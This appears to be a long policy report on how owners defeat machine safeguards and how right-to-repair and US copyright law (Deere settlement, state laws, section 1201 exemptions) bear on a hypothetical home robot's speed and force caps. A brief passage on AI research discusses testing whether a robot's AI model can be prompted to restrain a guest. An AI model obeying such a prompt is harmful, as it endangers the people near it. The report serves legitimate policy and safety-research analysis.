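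Electrek's *Europe's electric bike companies REALLY don't want you hacking your e-bike* (2021) reports that 68 companies and 15 national associations signed a commitment to prevent e-bike tampering. Without a comparable survey from before 2021, the Czech figure can't show whether the commitment worked. Some dealers may be undermining it, since SWOV also reports that many in Belgium seem willing to tune e-bikes.

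### Devices that imitate an attentive driver

Some owners defeat a safeguard without changing the machine's software. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel. The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 accessory advertised as a "nag reduction device", made the car register hands on the wheel when there were none.

In June 2018, NHTSA called Autopilot Buddy, a device that cheats Tesla's attention detection, unsafe and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter (NHTSA, 2018). Digital Trends' *NHTSA nixes Autopilot Buddy, a Tesla attention-detection cheating device* reports that the company had until June 29 to certify that it had stopped selling the device in the US. The regulator could act against one seller much more easily than against drivers, whose use of the device would be hard to see from outside the car.

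There is no reliable count of how many drivers use such devices or how many crashes they cause. But the case shows that secure boot protects a safeguard only if the owner can't feed the safeguard false information. If the home robot moved faster whenever its sensors detected nobody in the room, an owner could raise its speed by covering a sensor.

### Injuries after independent repair

Repairs should be counted separately from removals, because an owner who has a sensor replaced usually wants the safeguard to work. For its 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC asked the public for research, including data on the risks of repairs by consumers and independent shops, and held a workshop in July 2019. Most of the 22 responses to its request contained opinions and arguments instead of data.

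Manufacturers described several plausible dangers, such as an untrained person getting a shock from an unplugged microwave oven or a badly repaired smoke alarm failing in a fire. But the only incident they cited to the agency was a phone that overheated on an Australian flight in 2011. Investigators found that a misplaced screw, probably left by an unauthorised repairer, had punctured the battery.

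The FTC also found that manufacturers create some of the danger. Gluing a battery in place makes it easier to puncture during removal. One common type of battery cell comes in about six chemistries, and the cells look identical, so a repairer can fit the wrong one and start a fire. The FTC suggested labelling the cells.

An association of independent servicers told the FTC that only three of the more than 4,300 adverse events AdvaMed cites from the FDA's report on medical devices came with enough information to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to a death.

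The engine industry's spokesman has since used the EPA's pickup figures to oppose a repair bill in Maryland (Schaeffer, 2025, *Testimony of Allen Schaeffer, HB0842*). He warned that manufacturers could be held liable for supplying a service tool that let customers get around emissions controls. The EPA's figures are much stronger evidence than anything the FTC received, but they count deliberate removal with products that other companies made for the purpose. They don't show that access to makers' repair tools leads to more tampering, or that independent repairs injure people.

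### What predicts removal

Daily annoyance is the best-supported predictor of whether owners remove a safeguard. People who drove more were more likely to have a disabled interlock, and modified e-bikes were more common among people who rode further. Both groups encountered the safeguard more often. They may also have differed in other ways, such as income or confidence with machines, but drivers' own explanations also suggest that annoyance played a role.

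The counts don't clearly show that owners remove safeguards more often when other people bear the harm, as with diesel exhaust. Owners disabled the interlock, which protected their own lives, at about twice the estimated rate for diesel emissions controls. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different methods, but many owners clearly disabled the interlock despite the risk to themselves. Whether removing a safeguard harms others matters more for deciding whether to prevent the removal than for predicting how often owners will do it.

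Ready-made tools make it easier to remove a safeguard from each machine, even for people without technical skill. The EPA identified 57 lines of delete software from 32 manufacturers, and invoices for delete products went to all 50 states and about 83 per cent of US counties. Demand also attracts sellers, so a market is partly a sign that many owners already want the safeguard gone. Owners didn't need such a market to disable the interlock, because most could do it themselves or ask a relative.

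The earlier example assumed that 5,000 of 100,000 robot owners would raise the force cap if it were an option in a menu. Measured rates for other machines range from about 10 per cent for Czech e-bikes to 33 per cent for the interlock, and those owners had to do more than open a menu. If 15 per cent of robot owners raised the cap, there would be 15 injuries a year instead of 5, at the same invented risk of 1 injury per 1,000 altered robots a year.

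Owners would probably remove some of the six safety properties more often than others. An owner who has to wait for a slow robot will notice the speed cap every day, while the force cap matters only when something heavy needs lifting. The ban on entering the nursery becomes a nuisance once the room has been turned into an office. The emergency stop hardly affects normal use, so few people would have a reason to remove it unless it kept stopping the robot by mistake.

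## Whether repair can be opened while a safeguard stays locked

Calibrating the home robot's arm after a repair and raising its force cap may require the same software. If the maker could supply a tool that calibrates the arm but can't raise the cap, owners could repair their robots without putting anyone else at risk, and much of the dispute over locks would disappear.

### Deere's two versions of one program

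The most detailed attempt to open repair on large machines comes from a competition case against Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors. The FTC sued in January 2025, and five states eventually took part. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the case centred on Service ADVISOR, a program that communicates with a tractor's controllers, the small computers that run its engine and other systems. Dealers had the full version, but farmers and independent repairers could get only a reduced one that couldn't reprogram controllers, gave incomplete diagnoses and left out Deere's troubleshooting database.

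The government argued that Deere had illegally monopolised the repairs that need the full version, and that farmers therefore paid more and waited longer, including at planting and harvest time. It cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Deere replied that it couldn't monopolise these repairs because its dealers perform them. In June 2025 the judge rejected that argument at an early stage of the case, because Deere decided who could use the program.

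In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a related suit by farmers, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). Deere settled with the government on July 8 without admitting or denying wrongdoing. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), Ferguson supported the settlement although he had voted against suing, so the policy has survived a change of administration.

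The settlement is a proposed court order, and the FTC notes that such orders have the force of law only when a judge approves and signs them. The judge had not signed the version filed in July, and in early September the National Agricultural Law Center told farmers that the settlement still needed final approval. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime.

### What Deere has to open

The text, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois as *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), would bind Deere for ten years from the day the judge signs. Deere must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". It must also offer them any new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. An appendix lists 27 functions, including:

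- replacing and reprogramming controllers, which the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Secures Settlement with Deere & Company* (2026) says includes pairing new electronic parts with the machine
- disabling and resetting electronic locks and immobilisers so that someone can carry out a repair
- calibrating settings "consistent with factory specifications"
- restoring full operation, in connection with a repair, after an emissions fault has shut the machine down
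- reprogramming and diagnosing a machine offline, by December 31, 2026.

Most of the functions have no later deadline. Some functions on a few models depend on permission from an unnamed engine supplier.

The order uses the factory's specifications to separate repair from modification. Deere has to supply whatever a machine needs to work fully within those specifications, but the order doesn't require it to accept software a farmer has written or an engine setting outside the factory range.

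If the dealers' program loads only software that Deere has signed and accepts only factory values for settings, Deere can give it to every farmer without letting them alter a safeguard. But if the program accepts any value, and Deere has been relying on dealers to enter sensible ones, sharing it also gives farmers control of those settings.

The same is true of the home robot. A calibration program that presses the arm against a gauge and stores a correction is fairly safe to share, but one that lets the user set the maximum force is not. The maker could remove that setting, but under an order like Deere's it would have to remove it from its dealers' version too.

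### Turning a control off to repair it

Some repairs require a mechanic to switch off a safeguard temporarily. Manufacturers of diesel machines had told repairers that emissions law prevented manufacturers from helping with such work. The EPA rejected that reading for tractors and other off-road machines in a letter dated January 30, 2026 and issued in February. EPA's *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026) says the law allows people to take an engine out of its certified configuration for maintenance or repair if they restore that configuration before the engine goes back into service. It adds that the law doesn't limit who may have the tools to do this.

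A second letter, dated July 1, applies the same rule to road vehicles. EPA (2026) also reminds manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the emissions repair information they give their own service centres, though manufacturers don't have to share software code. The letter followed a June presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix". Both letters are non-binding guidance.

Neither letter names anyone to verify that the mechanic has restored the engine. The February letter suggests that the machine's software could do part of this verification. The override should last only as long as the repair requires and then end automatically. If the original fault is still there, the engine should return to reduced power. This would catch a farmer who uses the override to avoid fixing a broken sensor, but not one who has installed delete software, because that software controls the check.

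The home robot could have a similar repair mode, which might suspend the force cap for 30 minutes while a technician tests a new motor. If anyone can restart the mode as soon as it ends, an owner can keep the cap off all day by restarting it every half hour. The maker could prevent this by making the robot pass a test before it leaves repair mode, such as pressing on a gauge and stopping at 100 newtons. Until it passed, the arm would move only very slowly. The technician could do the whole job without asking the maker's permission, and the record of software changes would show when the cap was off.

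The robot can also get false readings from a gauge that the owner has altered. An independent inspector with a separate gauge would provide better evidence, but someone would have to pay for the visit. For most repairs to a 60 kg household machine, a self-test is probably the most that owners would tolerate.

### Technicians with credentials

Carmakers already restrict some repair functions to approved people. In the US, the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit organisation of carmakers, toolmakers and repairers, keeps a register of locksmiths and technicians who have passed a background check. People on the register can obtain key codes and reset immobilisers. For each job, they must record evidence that the customer has a right to the car. The EPA praises NASTF's wider work in closing gaps in repair information.

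Europe has a similar scheme called SERMI. Independent inspectors approve repair businesses and their individual employees, who then use digital certificates to access carmakers' anti-theft functions.

Owners can take work to an independent shop that only a dealer could do before, but the function stays closed to owners who do their own repairs. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) describes a Ford Ranger Raptor owner who replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module and bought Ford's diagnostic software and an adapter. The software required professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system, so the owner could not complete the brake repair. The owner said that, with the new part fitted, the truck would either not start or cut out when shifted into drive.

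These schemes are a poor fit for the home robot's force cap because they check whether the customer owns the machine, and the owner who wants 900 newtons would pass. The technician would have to refuse a paying customer, and the log is the main check on a dishonest technician. If most shops record one or two changes to force caps a year and one shop records forty, the maker can investigate that shop. This deters people who would lose their livelihood along with their credentials, but it does little about a stolen or borrowed login.

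Logged access also conflicts with some new repair rules. Maryland's wheelchair law, for instance, requires makers to provide software tools that work without an internet connection or the maker's authorisation. Deere's offline mode raises the same problem. A tool can store its log and upload it later, but an owner can avoid sending the log by never reconnecting the tool.

### What access costs mechanics

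Checking credentials takes time. In *Closing Shop* (November 2026), Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly try to measure how much time mechanics already lose to carmakers' software. They surveyed independent repair shops across the US, checked manufacturers' software prices, read their contracts and used a model to estimate the national cost.

About one in five repairs at these shops needs the manufacturer's software. The mechanics' median estimate of the time spent buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting was 1.25 hours for each of those repairs. Across the country, that is 83 million hours a year, equal to the working time of 42,000 technicians. TechSpot reports that the researchers valued each hour at $140, which gives about $12 billion a year, not counting the cost of subscriptions. In the past year, 88 per cent of the mechanics had turned away at least one repair because they couldn't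 get or afford the software.

The $12 billion figure is much less certain than its precision suggests. It rests on mechanics' estimates of their own time, and shops that struggle with software had the most reason to answer, so it may be too high. But a median doesn't reflect how long the worst delays are, so a few very long waits could make the true total higher.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. Wiens runs the parts seller iFixit, while Proctor and O'Reilly work for US PIRG Education Fund and FULU, two groups that campaign for repair rights. The report ends with demands for new laws, including ones that would make basic diagnostic software free and cap the price of other software at $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car.

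A smaller inquiry by the US Government Accountability Office, which has no products to sell, found a similar problem. Nine of the 14 independent shops the office interviewed described limits on their access to vehicle data, according to 404 Media. The office also found that independent repair was still widely available.

A repair shop can adapt without closing by taking on less of some kinds of work. Ferraina (2026), a shop owner, says in *Right to Repair Survey*, a post on a mechanics' forum, that he doesn't have "a ton of issues" with repairs, but he barely works on German cars any more because reprogramming them takes so long.

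The figures in *Closing Shop* also allow a rough estimate of what added checks would cost. If the 83 million hours represent 1.25 hours per repair, about 66 million repairs a year need manufacturers' software. One extra minute on each would take 1.1 million hours, worth about $155 million. The cost would be far lower if manufacturers required credentials only for the few jobs that affect a safeguard or an anti-theft system. Wiens and colleagues ask for something close to this when they call for an end to "secure gateways for regular repairs".

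### Locking one setting

A maker that locks the dangerous setting and opens everything else can avoid vetting anyone. Wi-Fi routers were an early test of this approach. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how strongly a router may transmit, because a stronger signal can interfere with other people's equipment. In 2016 the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over routers that let users exceed the US limits by changing a country setting.

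TP-Link had already begun blocking all outside software on its routers to comply with newer FCC rules. That kept the radio within its limits but stopped owners from adding features or fixing security flaws themselves. In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work on ways to let owners install outside software while keeping the radio limits in force. The FCC thus made clear that it needed TP-Link to control only the radio.

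This arrangement gives owners more freedom than any other that keeps a software limit. On the home robot, the separate safety controller described earlier would play this role and could still let the owner lower the force cap.

Opening repair while keeping a safeguard locked fails if the locked setting depends on an open one. For example, a locked cap on a robot arm's force depends on a calibration file that converts the sensors' electrical signals to newtons. If the file is wrong, the arm may press with 200 newtons while the controller reads 100. The maker therefore has to protect the calibration as well as the cap, but a repairer needs to change the calibration after replacing a sensor.

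One solution is for the controller to test each new calibration against the arm's known weight of 10 kg. It can calculate what the shoulder sensor should read when the empty arm is stretched out level, and reject the calibration if the reading is far off. Repairers could then recalibrate the arm freely within a narrow range. An owner could still defeat the test by attaching weights to the arm, but that takes more deliberate effort than editing a file.

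The other weakness is that a maker has to design the separation, test it and keep it working through years of updates, whereas locking the whole machine takes little extra work. TP-Link chose to lock everything until a regulator pressed it to look for a narrower solution.

### Reading data without changing settings

A repairer who can read a machine's fault codes and sensor data can often find the problem without being able to change anything. For the home robot, read access would also let an inspector or a second-hand buyer check the force cap. Read access poses close to zero risk to bystanders, although the data may reveal a lot about the household.

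Massachusetts voters approved a broad version of this right for cars in 2020. Their law covers telematics, the systems that send a car's data to its maker over a mobile network. Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025) explains that, from model year 2022, cars with these systems must have "an inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the law entitles owners to see "mechanical data" in a mobile app and share it with an independent shop.

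The law also covers commands to the car's components when a repair requires them, and this led to a dispute over safety. In June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers that federal law overrode the Massachusetts requirement. It warned that attackers could use open remote access to interfere with steering, acceleration or braking in many cars at once. In August it accepted a compromise in which carmakers could provide access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which requires the user to be in or near the car.

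The compromise protects cars from distant strangers, but it doesn't separate repair from modification, because an owner in the driver's seat is within Bluetooth range. The commands the car accepted would determine whether that owner could remove a safeguard.

Carmakers had sued to block the law in 2020. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2025 because the judge read the law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal rules, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. The state's attorney general called the ruling a "significant victory" for voters. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told WBUR (2025) that the decision "will introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles".

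The Alliance appealed. Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*, describes the hearing that February. The carmakers argued that the law lets them control access only through a shared platform that doesn't exist, which effectively forbids them to control it at all. The state replied that they could comply by switching telematics off in Massachusetts, as two manufacturers had done. One judge said she was "troubled" by that answer, and others pointed out that NHTSA considers telematics potentially important for safety.

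The judges suggested mediation to find a technical solution, but the attorney general declined. Bigelow and Wilson (2026) report in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* that the court had still not ruled by late August. Maine has a similar law, which carmakers are also challenging. The state's legislature has created a commission to oversee compliance and has given carmakers until September 2027 to provide standardised access.

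A data right can fail if the maker withdraws the feature that produces the data, as the two manufacturers did when they switched off telematics. Even with the data, a mechanic may be unable to finish a repair. The mechanic can read that a brake sensor has failed, but the replacement may not work until someone enters it in the car's software. A right only to read data would leave that step with the dealer.

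### Making machines accept new parts

Some states have therefore banned parts pairing, first Oregon and then Washington. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey, explains that Washington's law forbids makers of digital electronics from using pairing to prevent someone from installing a working replacement part, to make the product work less well, or to show misleading warnings about the part that the user can't immediately dismiss. The law has a narrow exception for some fingerprint readers and similar components.

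The Deere order lets Deere keep pairing parts but requires it to give farmers the pairing tool. Texas law is more generous to manufacturers. It lets them require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part works, according to the Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026).

A ban lets the owner buy a cheaper part, or take one from a scrapped machine, without asking the maker. The robot's software stays locked, so the force cap remains in place. There are few objections to a ban for parts like a battery cover or a wheel.

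Parts that a safeguard depends on are a harder case. A second-hand force sensor that reads half the true force would be as dangerous as a wrong calibration file. Pairing can prevent this, since the maker can approve only sensors it has tested, but it also rejects other sensors that work correctly. A self-test is better because it would accept any sensor that reads correctly, whoever made it.

The wording of the bans may allow such a test. Washington's ban protects "functional" replacement parts, and a sensor that misreads by half is arguably not functional. A maker that slowed the arm until the sensor passed would have a good argument that it was checking the part's performance rather than its origin. No court appears to have decided this.

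The maker might want to pair the arms with the original computer so that an owner can't hide a burned fuse by replacing the computer, but a ban might forbid that too. The maker could instead let a replacement computer work and permanently record the date of the swap, so that a buyer could see that part of the history is missing.

### Which laws cover cars and home robots

By July 2026, 13 states had passed repair laws, according to Faegre Drinker. Only Maine and Massachusetts cover cars. Maryland and Nevada cover only wheelchairs and other mobility devices. The other nine cover consumer electronics or digital equipment, and at least six of them exclude motor vehicles.

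None of the nine appears to mention home robots, so whether they cover one depends on their general definitions. Minnesota's definition is among the broadest and includes any hardware that depends on digital electronics to function. The judgements in the table are interpretations of these definitions, which no court has applied to a robot.

| State | Would it cover the home robot? | Provision that matters for safeguards |
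|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Probably | Makers may withhold tools that would compromise cybersecurity |
| Washington | Probably | Bans parts pairing |
| Texas | Probably | Makers may require remote authorisation of parts |
| Kansas | Probably, if made for sale there from July 2027 | Makers may refund or replace the product instead |
| Colorado | Probably | Makers must supply embedded software |
| Oregon | Possibly | Bans parts pairing |
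| California | Possibly | Parts and tools for seven years if the price is above $100 |
| New York | Doubtful | Excludes home appliances with digital components |
| Connecticut | Doubtful | Covers televisions, game consoles and major appliances |

Several of these states also exclude medical devices, which could matter for a robot sold to care for someone with a disability. The refund option, which Texas also offers, lets a maker keep every lock if it pays refunds instead. Refunds may be cheap for a $60 speaker but not for a humanoid robot.

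Enforcement has been weak so far. In most of these states only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in Texas manufacturers first get 30 days to correct a violation. Techdirt's *'Right To Repair' State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026), an opinion article by a supporter of such laws, reports no sign of any state enforcing a new one. Some of the laws are too recent for the lack of enforcement to mean much, but others have been in force for years.

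Congress has not passed a national repair law. The REPAIR Act, introduced in February 2025, would have given car owners and the shops they choose the same vehicle data as dealers, including data that cars send wirelessly. At a House hearing in January 2026, industry groups argued that the bill would weaken safety and expose drivers' data, according to S&P Global's *Automotive industry debates REPAIR and SAFE acts in US House subcommittee hearing* (2026).

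In May a House committee approved a narrower version as part of a larger vehicle bill. Bigelow and Wilson explain that it drops the wireless data provisions. It would turn carmakers' voluntary agreements on sharing diagnostic and repair information into law, and the FTC would enforce them. The bill was still pending in late August. Because it applies only to motor vehicles, a home robot's owner would still have to rely on state law.

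## When copyright law lets an owner break a digital lock

State repair laws can require a company to hand over tools and manuals. If the company refuses or isn't covered by the law, an owner may want to break the digital lock without the company's help. State law can't authorise that, because section 1201 of US copyright law is a federal ban on circumvention. Only Congress or the Librarian of Congress can relax the ban.

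### A piracy law that covers firmware

Congress wrote section 1201 with copied films and music in mind. In a September 2026 opinion, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that Congress was responding to "the ease with which pirates could copy and distribute" digital works. The court said the law backed "digital walls" such as encryption and passwords with legal penalties (LAW.co, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026).

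The law applies to robots because US copyright protects computer programs as well as songs, and the home robot's firmware is a program. An owner who bypasses the boot lock to change the speed cap may therefore break the law without copying anything. Public Knowledge, a US digital-rights group, points out that the ban applies "even when there is no copyright infringement". *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a guide from the law firm Tucker Law, warns readers not to assume that fair use alone makes bypassing a lock legal.

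Copyright doesn't cover how a gearbox turns. If the maker limited the robot to 1 metre per second with gears instead of software, an owner could swap the gears without any risk under section 1201, even though this would endanger a visitor as much as removing a software limit would.

Some boot locks may not qualify, because section 1201 protects only measures that control access to a copyrighted work. In 2004 another appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, which had sued under the section to stop a company selling chips that let its printers accept rival toner cartridges. The court ruled this way partly because anyone who bought a printer could read its program without getting past the lock. A robot maker that published its firmware but blocked altered copies might face the same objection. A maker that blocked altered copies and also encrypted its firmware would have a stronger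 claim, so the law gives makers a reason to hide software that outsiders could usefully inspect.

### One ban on the act, another on the tools

Section 1201 bans circumvention and separately bans supplying the means for it. The second ban covers making, importing, selling or otherwise providing a product or service that is primarily designed to get past a digital lock, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

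The Librarian's three-year exemptions lift only the ban on the act of breaking a lock. Under the statute, an exemption is no defence to a claim under the tool ban. A car owner who writes a program to get past the lock on an engine controller may be acting legally, while a company that sold the owner the same program could be breaking the law, even if all its customers had an exemption. In practice, the exemptions are most useful to owners who can make their own tools.

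The ban on circumvention tools also covers services, so a repair shop that breaks a lock for an owner could face a claim that it is selling a circumvention service. The Copyright Office can't protect the shop from that claim, even though it expects people other than owners to use its exemptions. Independent servicing companies asked for the medical device exemption, and the vehicle data exemption mentions people acting on an owner's behalf.

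To get an exemption, supporters must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian decides. An exemption expires unless somebody asks to renew it. In 2021 the Librarian let people with disabilities bypass locks on video games to use other controllers. The Register thought the case for this exemption was so strong that she had urged Congress to make it permanent, but nobody petitioned to renew it in the next round and it lapsed.

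### What the 2024 rule permits

Four of the current exemptions matter most for the car and the home robot.

| Exemption | What people may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a function of a car, boat or farm vehicle | The vehicle is lawfully acquired and getting past the lock is a necessary step. Programs reached through a separate subscription are excluded. |
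| Vehicle data | Access, store and share operational data, including fault codes and data the vehicle sends wirelessly | Only for owners, lessees and people acting for them. The subscription exclusion applies here too. |
| Consumer devices | Diagnose, maintain or repair a device designed primarily for consumers | The device is lawfully acquired and getting past the lock is a necessary step. |
| Security research | Test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith | The researcher has lawfully acquired the device or has permission from whoever owns or runs the system. The work must avoid harm to people, and the results must serve mainly security or safety. |

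The first three exemptions also don't cover breaking a lock to access other copyrighted works, so an owner can't use a repair as an excuse to copy films from a car's entertainment system. The research exemption instead forbids using the results in ways that help people infringe copyright.

Only the vehicle exemption mentions modification. For consumer devices, the rule defines repair as making a device work again "in accordance with its original specifications" and any authorised changes to them. Game console owners may repair or replace only the disc drive, and must then restore any lock they disabled.

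### Two owners, two results

Suppose a car owner wants quicker acceleration and rewrites part of the engine software without changing the emissions controls. The owner bought the car lawfully, the software controls how the car functions, and nobody can change it without getting past the lock. If no other law forbids the change, the exemption applies.

The word "lawful" makes the exemption depend on other laws. If the same owner removes the emissions controls, the modification is illegal, so the exemption doesn't apply and the owner also violates section 1201. Paid features are harder to classify. Tesla sold the heated seats that the Berlin researchers unlocked as a one-off purchase, so the subscription exclusion may not apply, but Tesla could still argue that using them without paying isn't lawful.

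The second owner wants the home robot to walk at 2 metres per second instead of 1. The robot is a consumer device, so if a fault had left it stuck at half speed, the owner could get past the lock to restore the original 1 metre per second. Raising the cap to 2 is not a repair, because it exceeds the original specification and the maker hasn't authorised the change. Lowering the cap to half a metre per second before a toddler's visit isn't a repair either, unless the maker allows that setting.

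An update can make this distinction unclear. Suppose the robot left the factory with a cap of 1.5 metres per second and the maker later lowered it to 1. The owner could argue that returning to 1.5 restores the original specification. The maker would reply that the update was an authorised change and is now part of the specification. The rule doesn't specify who has to authorise a change, or what happens if the owner never wanted it.

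The two results differ because of what people requested and the evidence they supplied. Vehicle owners asked for permission to modify software and won it, while the exemption for consumer devices grew out of requests to repair them. The difference has little to do with danger, since a car at 100 km/h can kill people far more easily than a robot at walking pace, yet the car's owner may modify its software and the robot's owner may not.

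### Other exemptions a robot owner might try

The robot's owner could try to use the more generous category for vehicles, but a court would probably not count a household humanoid as a vehicle. Although the robot moves over land under its own power, the rule's examples of vehicles are cars, boats, commercial vehicles and farm machinery.

The exemption for voice assistants is more promising. It lets people get past a lock to run lawfully obtained applications or to remove software. It covers devices that mainly take spoken input, are designed to run a wide variety of programs, and are "designed to be installed in a home or office". A robot that takes spoken requests meets part of this definition. The maker would argue that the exemption is for smart speakers, and that a machine that walks around is not "installed". If a court sided with the owner, the owner might be free to delete the program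 that enforces the speed cap but not to change the number in it.

The research exemption covers correcting a security flaw as well as finding one, so an owner who learned of a backdoor like the one reported in Unitree's Go1 could remove it. The work must be solely for finding or correcting such flaws, which rules out also raising the robot's speed cap.

Another exemption helps enforce free-software licences. The developers of a robot's walking program, for example, may get past the lock on a lawfully acquired robot to investigate whether its maker has broken the program's licence. They must reasonably believe that the investigation is necessary and have legal standing to sue. An owner who only wants to install a modified version would usually not qualify.

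### The refusal on AI research

In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study the trustworthiness of generative AI, including whether systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. They argued that the law deterred this work because online platforms use safeguards such as account logins.

The Register of Copyrights recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Register had narrowed the request to AI systems that companies offer as online services, and found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services. An exemption from section 1201 wouldn't reopen a researcher's account after a company closed it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright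 Office saying that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the Office was taking no position on the research itself.

NTIA had supported an exemption. It agreed that section 1201 would not apply to most of what the researchers described, but thought that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said that the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

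For the home robot, the refusal matters most if the AI model runs on the maker's server. A researcher then needs the maker's permission to use the service when testing whether the model will follow an order to hold a guest down. If the model runs on a robot the researcher owns, the security research exemption may apply, but only if a failure to refuse counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability", which the rule doesn't define. A way to prompt a robot to restrain someone is arguably a vulnerability. The robot's refusal is not one if it works properly, so the exemption wouldn't cover an owner who wanted to remove it.

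### No defence under other laws

The vehicle exemption comes with a warning that it doesn't protect anyone from liability under other laws, and it names Department of Transportation and Environmental Protection Agency regulations as examples. The research exemption has a similar warning that mentions the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

The text on consumer devices contains no such sentence, but the result is the same because the Librarian can lift only a ban in copyright law. In the 2024 rule, the Register repeated that exemptions don't excuse anyone from complying with other laws. She also said her office generally leaves other regulatory schemes out of its analysis. An exemption for repairing scanners or modifying cars is therefore no evidence that the government considers the work safe.

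The maker can also still bring ordinary copyright claims, because the exemptions apply only to uses that don't infringe. If an owner posts a complete altered copy of the robot's firmware for others to download, the maker can sue the owner for distributing its program, even if getting past the lock was legal.

### The device makers' lawsuit

The medical device exemption has faced the most serious court challenge. AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, another trade association, sued the Librarian in February 2022. They argued that the repairs infringed copyright, so no exemption could cover them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption on September 1, 2026.

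The court went through the four factors that US law uses to judge fair use:

- **Purpose.** The makers wrote the software to operate a device, while independent servicers use it to turn a broken device into a working one. They charge for labour and expertise and don't sell the software.
- **Nature of the work.** The software is functional, which puts it further from the core of copyright than a novel.
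- **Amount used.** Servicers may need a whole program, but the repair requires it.
- **Market harm.** The software comes with the machine. One of the associations had itself told the Copyright Office that the software had no independent market beyond the devices.

The associations compared the servicers to someone who sells tickets to an illegally downloaded film. The court replied that such a person hasn't made a broken film watchable again.

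The ruling is narrower than a general right to repair. The judges stressed that they were reviewing an agency's decision, not a copyright infringement suit, so they asked whether the Librarian had decided reasonably on the evidence available. The associations' main argument, that separate repair software exists and has its own market, failed largely because they had given the Copyright Office no evidence of this.

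They had another chance when objections to renewing the exemption came due on September 28, less than four weeks after the ruling. AdvaMed's sworn declarations about separately sold servicing software were the kind of evidence the court had found missing. Gayed quotes the Copyright Office's conclusion that the new material "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record".

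The home robot's maker could use the same argument against the exemption for consumer devices. The court's reasoning also does not support an owner who wants to make the robot faster, because it depends on restoring a machine that has stopped working.

### The 2027 round

The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals for the tenth round on October 28, 2026. It had received 43 renewal petitions, and only the medical exemption has to go through the full process again. According to DOTmed, a medical equipment trade website, hospitals and servicers can keep using the current version until October 2027, when it is due to expire.

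People also filed 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, by Gayed's count, compared with 11 in the previous round. The Office has sorted the requests into ten classes, one of which includes medical device repair. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and anyone replying to the opponents by March 22. Hearings follow in the spring, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

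No existing exemption is specifically for robots. The list in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes phones, televisions, routers, 3D printers and many other products, but not robots. Gayed describes proposed classes that include captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none is specifically for robots. A robot's owner therefore has to fit it into a category written for another machine. The table shows the likely results under the 2024 rule, although no court has tested them.

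| Robot | Exemption most likely to apply | Could it cover raising a speed cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car or tractor | Vehicles | Yes, if the change is otherwise lawful |
| Home robot | Consumer devices | No |
| Robot arm in a restaurant kitchen | Commercial food preparation equipment | No |
| Surgical robot | Medical devices | No |
| Humanoid in a factory | None for repair | No |

The last row follows from another refusal in 2024. Public Knowledge and iFixit had asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment in general, with support from NTIA, the Justice Department's antitrust division and the FTC. The Register found enough evidence only for equipment used to prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as ice cream machines. iFixit welcomed that result in *Victory Is Sweet* but said it didn't go "nearly far enough". As a result, a household might legally get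 past a lock to repair a humanoid designed for homes, while a factory might not be allowed to do the same with a similar machine designed for industry.

The medical exemption covers at least some robots, since the imaging alliance's members make "surgery assisting robots", according to its parent organisation, NEMA (2024). It is the only exemption that clearly covers such robots, and its renewal is in doubt. Any change affecting other robots would most likely come in Class 8, the repair class, which has several subclasses. The Librarian's decisions will last only until 2030.

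### Canada's permanent exceptions

Canada amended its Copyright Act in November 2024 to let people get past a lock on a product's software to diagnose, maintain or repair the product, or to make programs and devices work together. Both exceptions are permanent, so nobody has to gather new evidence every three years to keep them.

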